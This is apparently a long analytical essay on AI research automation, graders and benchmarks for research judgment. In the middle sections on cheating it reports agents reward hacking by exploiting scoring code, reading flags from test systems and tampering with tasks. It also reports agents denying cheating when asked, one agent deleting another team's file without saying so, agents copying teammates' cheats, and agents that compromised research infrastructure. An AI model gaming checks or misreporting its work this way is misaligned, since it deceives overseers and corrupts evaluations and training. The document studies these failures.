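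Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley prepared checks of this kind for research code in their benchmark, FrontierCS 2 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). They took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Its code is compared with the deleted code, which already runs on the paper's own workloads. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, beat the deleted code on 28 of the 48 tasks.

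This is a demanding test of research engineering. The grading works because the papers already contain the work that is hardest to grade: choosing a problem and a way to measure success, and showing that an improvement is possible.

Preparing a task for grading can take a lot of work. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a shared codebase, would accept an AI's code. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The original 150 tasks therefore took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work by one person. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 tasks would take one person around 200 years. This gives developers a strong reason to train on tasks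 that already come with tests or answers.

Much of the effort goes into finding flaws in the grader before a model can exploit them. Each task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to check that the grader accepts it. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ appropriately.

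Nobody can prepare a complete answer key for choosing a research direction, because the key would have to contain the results of research that nobody has done.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Programming seems to satisfy the verifier's law better than almost any other job, but unit tests check only part of a programmer's work. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that passing them is a proxy for working code.

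A grader can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a wrong solution that it accepts, often because the tests don't cover some case. A false negative is a correct solution that it rejects, for instance because a test checks for an error message whose exact wording the instructions never specified.

The first widely used benchmarks of software engineering had both flaws. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source projects and grades the fixes with tests. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review. According to Lu and colleagues, it found that models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected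 correct solutions.

Tests that only check a program's current output can't detect a fault that appears only when the code is later changed. One FrontierCode task was to write a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but, for multi-line warnings, used it only for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the program's error output. For now, this prints exactly the same text as a correct solution. But if someone later changes where the function sends its output, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to one place and the rest to another.

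FrontierCode therefore combines ordinary tests with other checks. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault. Another checks that the agent changed only the files it needed to. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability, which gives models another kind of grader to game. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as "blockers" scores zero, and one that meets them all is scored for overall quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

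Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, placed more emphasis on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a related part, for example, a thorough agent fixes both without being told. Scores fell sharply for some models and moderately for others:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
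| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The best and worst of these models were about 10 points apart on the older version and almost 28 points apart on the newer one. Models that look similar under a looser check can therefore differ a great deal under a stricter one. The reference solutions for the new tasks also change 89% more lines of code on average, so task size may also have widened the gap.

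The best score, 45.5%, is an average that counts failed solutions as zero. No passing solution can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of the solutions must pass. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the model's code, and the tasks are also deliberately difficult. The results show that writing mergeable code is harder for models than passing tests, which fits the view that models learn best what a test can check.

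Human work is also an imperfect standard for grading. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Audits often found that the merged code mishandled rare cases, and one audit found a security vulnerability.

### How often agents cheat

The model that split its warnings probably just made a poor choice. Other agents get around the check on purpose, or at least in a way they can identify as unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with a task's setup to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about these strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't approve. Clearer instructions alone may therefore not solve the problem.

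The rate of cheating now varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

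These rates have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Two models from the same company, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also differ by a factor of almost eight. So the training methods that today's leading models share don't make frequent cheating unavoidable, though the benchmark doesn't show which differences in training produced the lower rates.

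The kind of task also affects how hard it is to grade. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks that required them to break into a system and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Some models found published solutions online, and others read the flag from the testing system's files. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%. The grader only had to compare two pieces of text, so it made no errors about whether the flag was correct. But it couldn't determine whether the agent had obtained the flag by breaking into the system,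 which was the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

A strict warning that listed the forbidden behaviors reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the testing system.

Performance work, such as speeding up kernels, has the same weakness despite its precise scores. GSO is a benchmark in which models make existing software run faster. In the audit in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, an average of 30% of models' solutions were reward hacks. The correctness tests caught many but not all of these. The auditors had GPT-5 examine each solution several times and took a majority vote. They tuned this detector by checking hundreds of its verdicts by hand.

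Detection may not stop cheating among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Teams of research agents increasingly share code and results, so one bad shortcut could affect many experiments.

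### What a small error rate does to training

A grader that is right almost all the time can still reward a lot of wrong work when a task is hard. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are right, and the grader passes all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 50 right ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. About 28% of the rewarded attempts are therefore wrong, even though the grader judged 98.1% of all attempts correctly.

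More generally, if a share *q* of attempts are right, and the grader passes a share *s* of the right ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

(1 − *q*)*f* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

With *s* equal to 1, this gives:

| Share of attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are wrong, if the grader passes 2% of wrong ones | The same, if it passes 0.2% |
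|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 28% | 4% |
| 1% | 66% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 67% |

Within each column, the grader's accuracy stays the same and only the difficulty of the task changes. A faulty grader does the most damage on tasks that a model usually fails, which conflicts with the advice to train on those tasks. In practice the damage may be worse than the table suggests, because the share of wrong attempts that pass can rise as tasks get harder. Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are blocked.

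False negatives somewhat increase the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong. If the grader in the first example also rejected 30% of the right attempts, that share would be 35%.

GRPO reinforces wrong attempts that pass as strongly as right ones, because they get the same score. In a simplified model, training multiplies the probability of every rewarded kind of attempt by the same factor. The 5% of attempts that are right and the 1.9% that are wrong but pass therefore grow at the same rate until they make up all of the model's attempts. The measured score rises from 6.9% to 100%, but 28% of the attempts are still wrong.

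Real training can turn out better or worse than this. Accidental errors that a grader misses may have little in common, so the model may not learn to repeat them. A trick that works on many tasks, such as editing the tests, is much easier to reinforce. If the trick passes every time and the honest method passes 30% of the time, training will favor the trick.

Adding a second grader helps if the two make independent mistakes. Two such graders that each pass 2% of wrong attempts would together pass only 0.04%, and the share of rewarded work that is wrong would fall from 28% to under 1%. But graders built from similar tests or similar models probably miss many of the same errors, and training would reinforce the wrong attempts that both pass.

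If only 1% of attempts are right, a grader must pass no more than about one in 900 wrong attempts to keep wrong work below a tenth of what it rewards. For a coding task, engineers can estimate how often wrong attempts pass by writing wrong solutions and grading them. To do the same for choosing an ablation or a research direction, they would first need a large collection of choices that they knew to be good or bad.

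## Which research tasks agents now complete and which they do not

If AI improves fastest where results can be checked, agents should by now finish much of the checkable work in an AI laboratory and struggle with the rest. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 estimated how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following rates, where "inference and serving code" means code that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

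| Kind of task | Period | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

### How OpenAI made the estimates

The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, since nobody timed people doing the same work. For earlier figures, published in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify work sessions as successes or failures. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated method, so the two sets of figures don't form one trend.

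The September figures leave out uncertain outcomes, so the success rate mostly covers work that is fairly easy to grade, such as repairing a program. They are a more limited measure of judgment, because work that depends on it, such as planning an experiment, often has no clear outcome.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents finish 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. Their overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46% if routine tasks grew from 26% to 72% of their work. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, and the September report said researchers were moving in the other direction, toward giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Better agents probably explain a good part of the increase.

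Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but the drop is smaller than the extra time alone would suggest. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, and the risk of failure is the same in every hour, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones (0.46 × 0.46). The estimate was 35%. Perhaps agents are good at some kinds of tasks and bad at others regardless of length, or researchers hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to succeed.

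Agents also finish many tasks with some help. In the six months before the September report, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The person might have corrected a badly chosen experiment or just supplied a missing password, so this is ambiguous evidence about the agents' judgment, as is the minimal share of planning in their output.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment in interviews and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would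 keep their advantage in ideas.

### Why monitoring scores higher than serving code

The last two rows of the table seem to count against the claim. Agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at working on serving code. Yet engineers can test serving code by comparing its output with that of a slower, trusted version and measuring its speed, while deciding whether a strange bump in a training run matters takes some judgment.

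Part of the explanation may be that monitoring is easier to check than it sounds. Much of it is noticing that a number has crossed a limit or a machine has stopped responding. Most runs also behave normally most of the time. If four out of five checks find nothing wrong, an agent that always reports that everything is fine will be right 80% of the time. A test of judgment would have to count missed problems separately from false alarms.

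Model-serving code may also be harder to check than it seems. A large model runs on many GPUs, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic or with unusually long requests. A realistic test therefore needs a lot of expensive hardware, which makes it difficult to grade the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning requires. The code also has to work with a company's private software, so the agent may lack context that an experienced engineer has.

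However, serving tasks might be harder. Researchers' habits could also widen the gap if, for example, an engineer lets an agent monitor every run but asks for help with serving code only after failing to fix it alone.

Because these explanations are all plausible, the figures are a poor test of the claim. Someone who has seen the results can make almost any pattern fit by deciding afterward that monitoring was checkable and serving code wasn't. A better test would have people rate how checkable each kind of task is before they see the success rates, and would compare tasks of similar length. The figures do count against a cruder version of the claim, that agents are good at writing code and bad at everything else.

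### Research with a fixed metric

Agents do best relative to human experts on research problems where the goal is to improve a metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such projects.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Its smaller track starts from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, and sets a target validation loss of 3.28. Prime Intellect used agents to run a large search over training methods and reported that the agents beat the human baseline.

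That result shows that agents can improve a training recipe, but it has limits. Many useful ideas for the contest are public, so an agent may have learned them from published code or papers. The public record also leaves out most failed ideas, so it is hard to tell how good anyone's guesses were. A recipe tuned for 124 million parameters on eight GPUs may not help with a model a thousand times larger.

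Wen and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher for weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI more capable than themselves. Several agents worked on the problem in parallel over a long period, and a program scored their methods by how well the resulting strong model performed. The agents did better than human experts in a limited comparison.

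Agents may not lag in every kind of judgment. Finding a better training method takes experimental judgment, and the agents did well at it when a program could score the final result. They may have had good experimental judgment, or made up for mediocre judgment by trying many more ideas.

PostTrainBench tests whether agents can do post-training, meaning any training after pretraining, which laboratories do constantly. Agents get a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve its scores on question-answering tests. In a laboratory, researchers also have to decide which abilities a model should have and which tests would measure them, but PostTrainBench fixes both in advance. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the 81-page system card, the document describing the models'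 testing and safety, doesn't mention this contribution.

The two papers that expert reviewers rejected addressed research questions without a fixed metric. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all the engineering for both papers without human help but had difficulty with the research itself.

### Searching with a grader

A grader can also guide a search without any training on its scores, as in AlphaEvolve. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project (2026) uses a simple loop to improve the code that trains a small language model:

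1. An agent reads the current code and proposes a change.
2. A program runs a short training trial with the changed code.
3. The program measures the result, such as the training loss.
4. The agent keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise, then starts again.

The agent's own parameters stay the same throughout. Progress comes from trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

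Other systems search for better agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps new versions according to their scores on two programming benchmarks. AIDE2, from the company Weco, changes the tools and instructions that an automated experiment loop uses, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the changes that raise the scores.

When trials are short, search can make up for poor judgment. If a researcher's ideas work one time in five and an agent's work one time in 50, the researcher needs five trials on average to find an improvement and the agent needs 50. If a trial takes five minutes, the agent finds one in a little over four hours, which may be quicker than waiting for the researcher to come up with five ideas. If a trial takes a week and the hardware can run only one at a time, the agent needs almost a year and the researcher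 needs five weeks.

Search also magnifies the effect of noise. If an agent tests 100 changes that make no real difference, random variation will make the best of them look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and a loop that always keeps the highest score would accept it. Rerunning promising changes solves most of this problem but takes more compute.

An agent's success at a checkable task doesn't show how much RLVR contributed, because the agent may also do well by searching, testing its ideas as it goes. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same search loop with the same model before and after RLVR. Whether the success comes from training or search, a person usually has to choose the metric. As Kirgis and colleagues argue, agents can't choose which hypotheses to consider, or what evidence would settle a question, just by trying to raise a score.

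### How the slowest work limits the whole

If agents speed up only coding, Amdahl's law limits how much faster research as a whole can get. If coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of research work and agents make it five times faster, those 40 hours fall to 8. The total falls to 68 hours, which makes research about 1.47 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the other 60 hours would remain, so research would be only about 1.67 times faster.

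| What agents speed up | Hours left out of 100 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, two times | 80 | 1.25 |
| Coding, five times | 68 | 1.47 |
| Coding, without limit | 60 | 1.67 |
| Coding and 20 hours of other work, five times | 52 | 1.92 |

Once coding is five times faster, it accounts for only 12% of the remaining time, so speeding up another 20 hours of work by the same factor helps more than making coding instant. OpenAI similarly expected in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It added that compute also limits progress and may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

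The time agents save also depends on how much supervision they need. If a researcher spends half an hour explaining a three-hour task and checking the agent's result, then does the whole task alone when the agent fails, delegating saves an average of 11 minutes at a 23% success rate. At 46% it saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much, but the task still takes more than two hours of the researcher's time on average. This assumes that the researcher always notices a failure. Missing a subtle one could waste more time than the agent saved.

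Some of OpenAI's data may already show a bottleneck. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, discusses charts in the November report that show researchers' use of coding agents rising by about 900% since July. Lines of code followed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher almost leveled off. A shortage of ideas worth testing or a shortage of compute could explain this. OpenAI had also restricted some training in July and August after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

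### Measurements of whole laboratories

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term broadly, to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His claim could be consistent with the October finding, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and help from AI might keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

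METR, an outside evaluator, found a larger effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

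Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR estimated the pace of progress from benchmarks that consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, the tasks RLVR should help with most. If the claim about judgment is right, the pace of progress on those benchmarks could double while progress in judgment sped up much less.

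Forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that an AI can complete 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that these estimates are 33 times longer than the tasks agents can handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer for Google. The gap fits the view that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in research. Poor judgment is one possible reason for it, but real tasks also involve unfamiliar software and unclear instructions.

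If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must be helping with far more than coding. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that doubling the pace today would require researchers to be ten times as productive. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so labor would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar one of about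 12.

By the arithmetic above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90 of every 100 hours of work. Those hours would have to include much of experiment design and the interpretation of results, unless cheap experiments had made some of that work unnecessary. The lower estimate of 1.4 times would require labor to become only a little more than twice as productive, which AI could achieve while leaving nearly half of the work untouched.

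The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took no human time and the rest went no faster, researchers would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up in August, Claude would also have had to make people much faster at the work they still led.

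## Tests of experimental judgment against human experts

If AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, it must be good at designing experiments and interpreting their results. Two studies from 2026 compared models with human experts at this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, agents worked on open research questions and wrote the two papers, mentioned earlier, that experts rejected. In the other, the best model matched the experts' score with less than half as much computing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both, which makes the difference easier to explain.

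### Open questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to blind peer review, which is a noisy test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

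The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its parameters. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data make the model less accurate and stay silent when the data have changed harmlessly, and it has to do this without seeing the correct answers.

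Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for its own use, separate credit for GPUs, and full web access. It could start subagents, which are copies of the model that take on part of the work. The team stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also liked the agents' literature reviews and thought their first hypotheses were reasonable, because these resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

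The finished papers were much worse. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. In the alarm study, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from correct results. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that those signals don't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap".

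In the personality study, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The reviewer, David Africa, warned that this could be circular, because training on such text may raise the count of those words whether or not the agent has gained real control over the trait.

### Five ways the agents failed

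Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- **Misjudging what a good paper needs.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.
- **Responding to problems without creativity.** When a test or a review exposed a flaw in the design, the agents added caveats or made a smaller claim. They rarely designed a better experiment.
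- **Not backing out of dead ends.** The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but never changed course again.
- **Misjudging time and money.** The agents spent only about a third and two fifths of their credit. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
- **Losing track of instructions.** The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them.

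In the clearest example, the personality agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It settled on the first after five hours because a quick test gave some positive results, and it never seriously considered the other two.

Each agent had a subagent that read only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. Through fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections, including that the personality traits were hand-picked. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also trusted a lenient outside reviewing tool too much after it recommended accepting early drafts. Neither agent responded to the criticism by starting again with a different approach. Because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked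 just as accurate, so the study can't show whether such reviews would make good training rewards.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into early beliefs, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

### How much two rejections show

Two failures alone would be weak evidence, because an agent that could write an acceptable paper three times in ten would still fail twice in a row about half the time. But the scores were far below the bar and the same mistakes appeared in both runs, which makes the evidence stronger.

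The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some leaders of the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They disclose this as a possible bias and have released the reviews. AI as Normal Technology, where two of them write, says they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future studies.

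Faulty software could have contributed too. A bug reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. To test whether the setup caused the failures, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small experiments, and produced no original contribution. The original setup is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

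A more serious gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question and the same six days. The standard was a paper that had taken its authors months and far more computing. An expert might also have failed to write a publishable paper in six days, but probably would not have stopped exploring after five hours. The agents also had to submit something, whereas a person whose ideas had all failed could have decided not to publish.

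Kapoor and colleagues point out that in small, realistic evaluations like this one, luck can make results vary more between runs than between agents. They consider such tests most useful for showing what an agent can do. A failure is weaker evidence, because the agent might succeed on another run or with a better setup.

A larger study that used an AI judge instead gives similar results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark of 15 open problems, and for each one an agent must write a follow-up to a recent scientific paper. The original paper's author proposed each direction, and a scientist set the conditions for success. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyzes the results, nine agents produced 135 papers, and the judge graded each one four times. A paper had to pass three stages: honest reporting, completeness, and the standard a scientist in the field would expect. Only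 21 passed the first stage, and none passed all three. The grading is strict, since a paper fails a stage if it misses one criterion, and nobody has reported how often human papers would pass. Still, the results make it less likely that the outcomes of the two shadow evaluations were just bad luck.

### Judgment measured in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental judgment on problems that come with a score. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published a similar one, in which a researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a messy nine-language pool ten times as large. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages.

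To separate judgment from coding, the benchmark has the model under test act as the researcher and describe each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, then reports the results without interpreting them. The researcher then decides what to do next. AI monitors block descriptions that are too vague to carry out and reports that contain research advice. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and five days in total. The researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

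The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets as the models but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline. This is a demanding standard for the models, whose results are averaged over six runs per task.

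Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach it

If the expert reaches a score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the model finishes its 40 GPU-hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

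| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
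| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's final score.

Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline, and its confidence interval excludes a tie. It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's results vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its result barely changes when all scores are based on the other seven.

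The 2.30 also comes from an indirect comparison with people. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the results into human units, using models they could measure on both scales. They did this because a direct comparison can't show how far a model has surpassed the expert's best score.

#### Fast and slow progress in the same data

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores did not accelerate and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. At these rates, the multiplier grows sixteenfold in a year and the final score less than twofold.

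Both trends can hold because extra computing brings diminishing gains. Suppose that, late in a run, doubling the computing raises the score by only 10%. A researcher 2.3 times as efficient as the expert would then finish 12% ahead, close to the 14% lead that Opus 5.5 had. Small differences in final score can therefore correspond to large differences in the time needed to reach a given score.

A higher multiplier benefits a laboratory that wants its experts' results sooner. The slower trend in final scores is a better guide for forecasting results that those experts would not reach in 40 hours.

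The fast trend doesn't seem to depend on the details of the calculation. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, or left out the newest models, the typical estimate of the doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. But the trend covers less than a year, and it describes progress on small experiments with quick, precise scores.

### Where TasteVal makes judgment easier

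Researchers often have to decide how to measure progress. To imitate this on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a score existed but not how it worked, and took away the validation data and all feedback on scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Hiding the metric roughly halved the multiplier, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The true effect for Opus 5.0 could be anything from a loss of four fifths to no loss. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the metric while they worked.

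The models built their own tests to replace the missing metric in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and found public datasets to match. Opus 4.5 usually tested on a part of its own training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is an important part of experimental judgment, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

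The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

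Fable 5.1 nevertheless did at least as well as the experts overall. A likely reason is that the tasks have little noise by design, so skipping repeats saves computing and seldom leads to a wrong conclusion. In noisier research, the same habit would produce more false discoveries.

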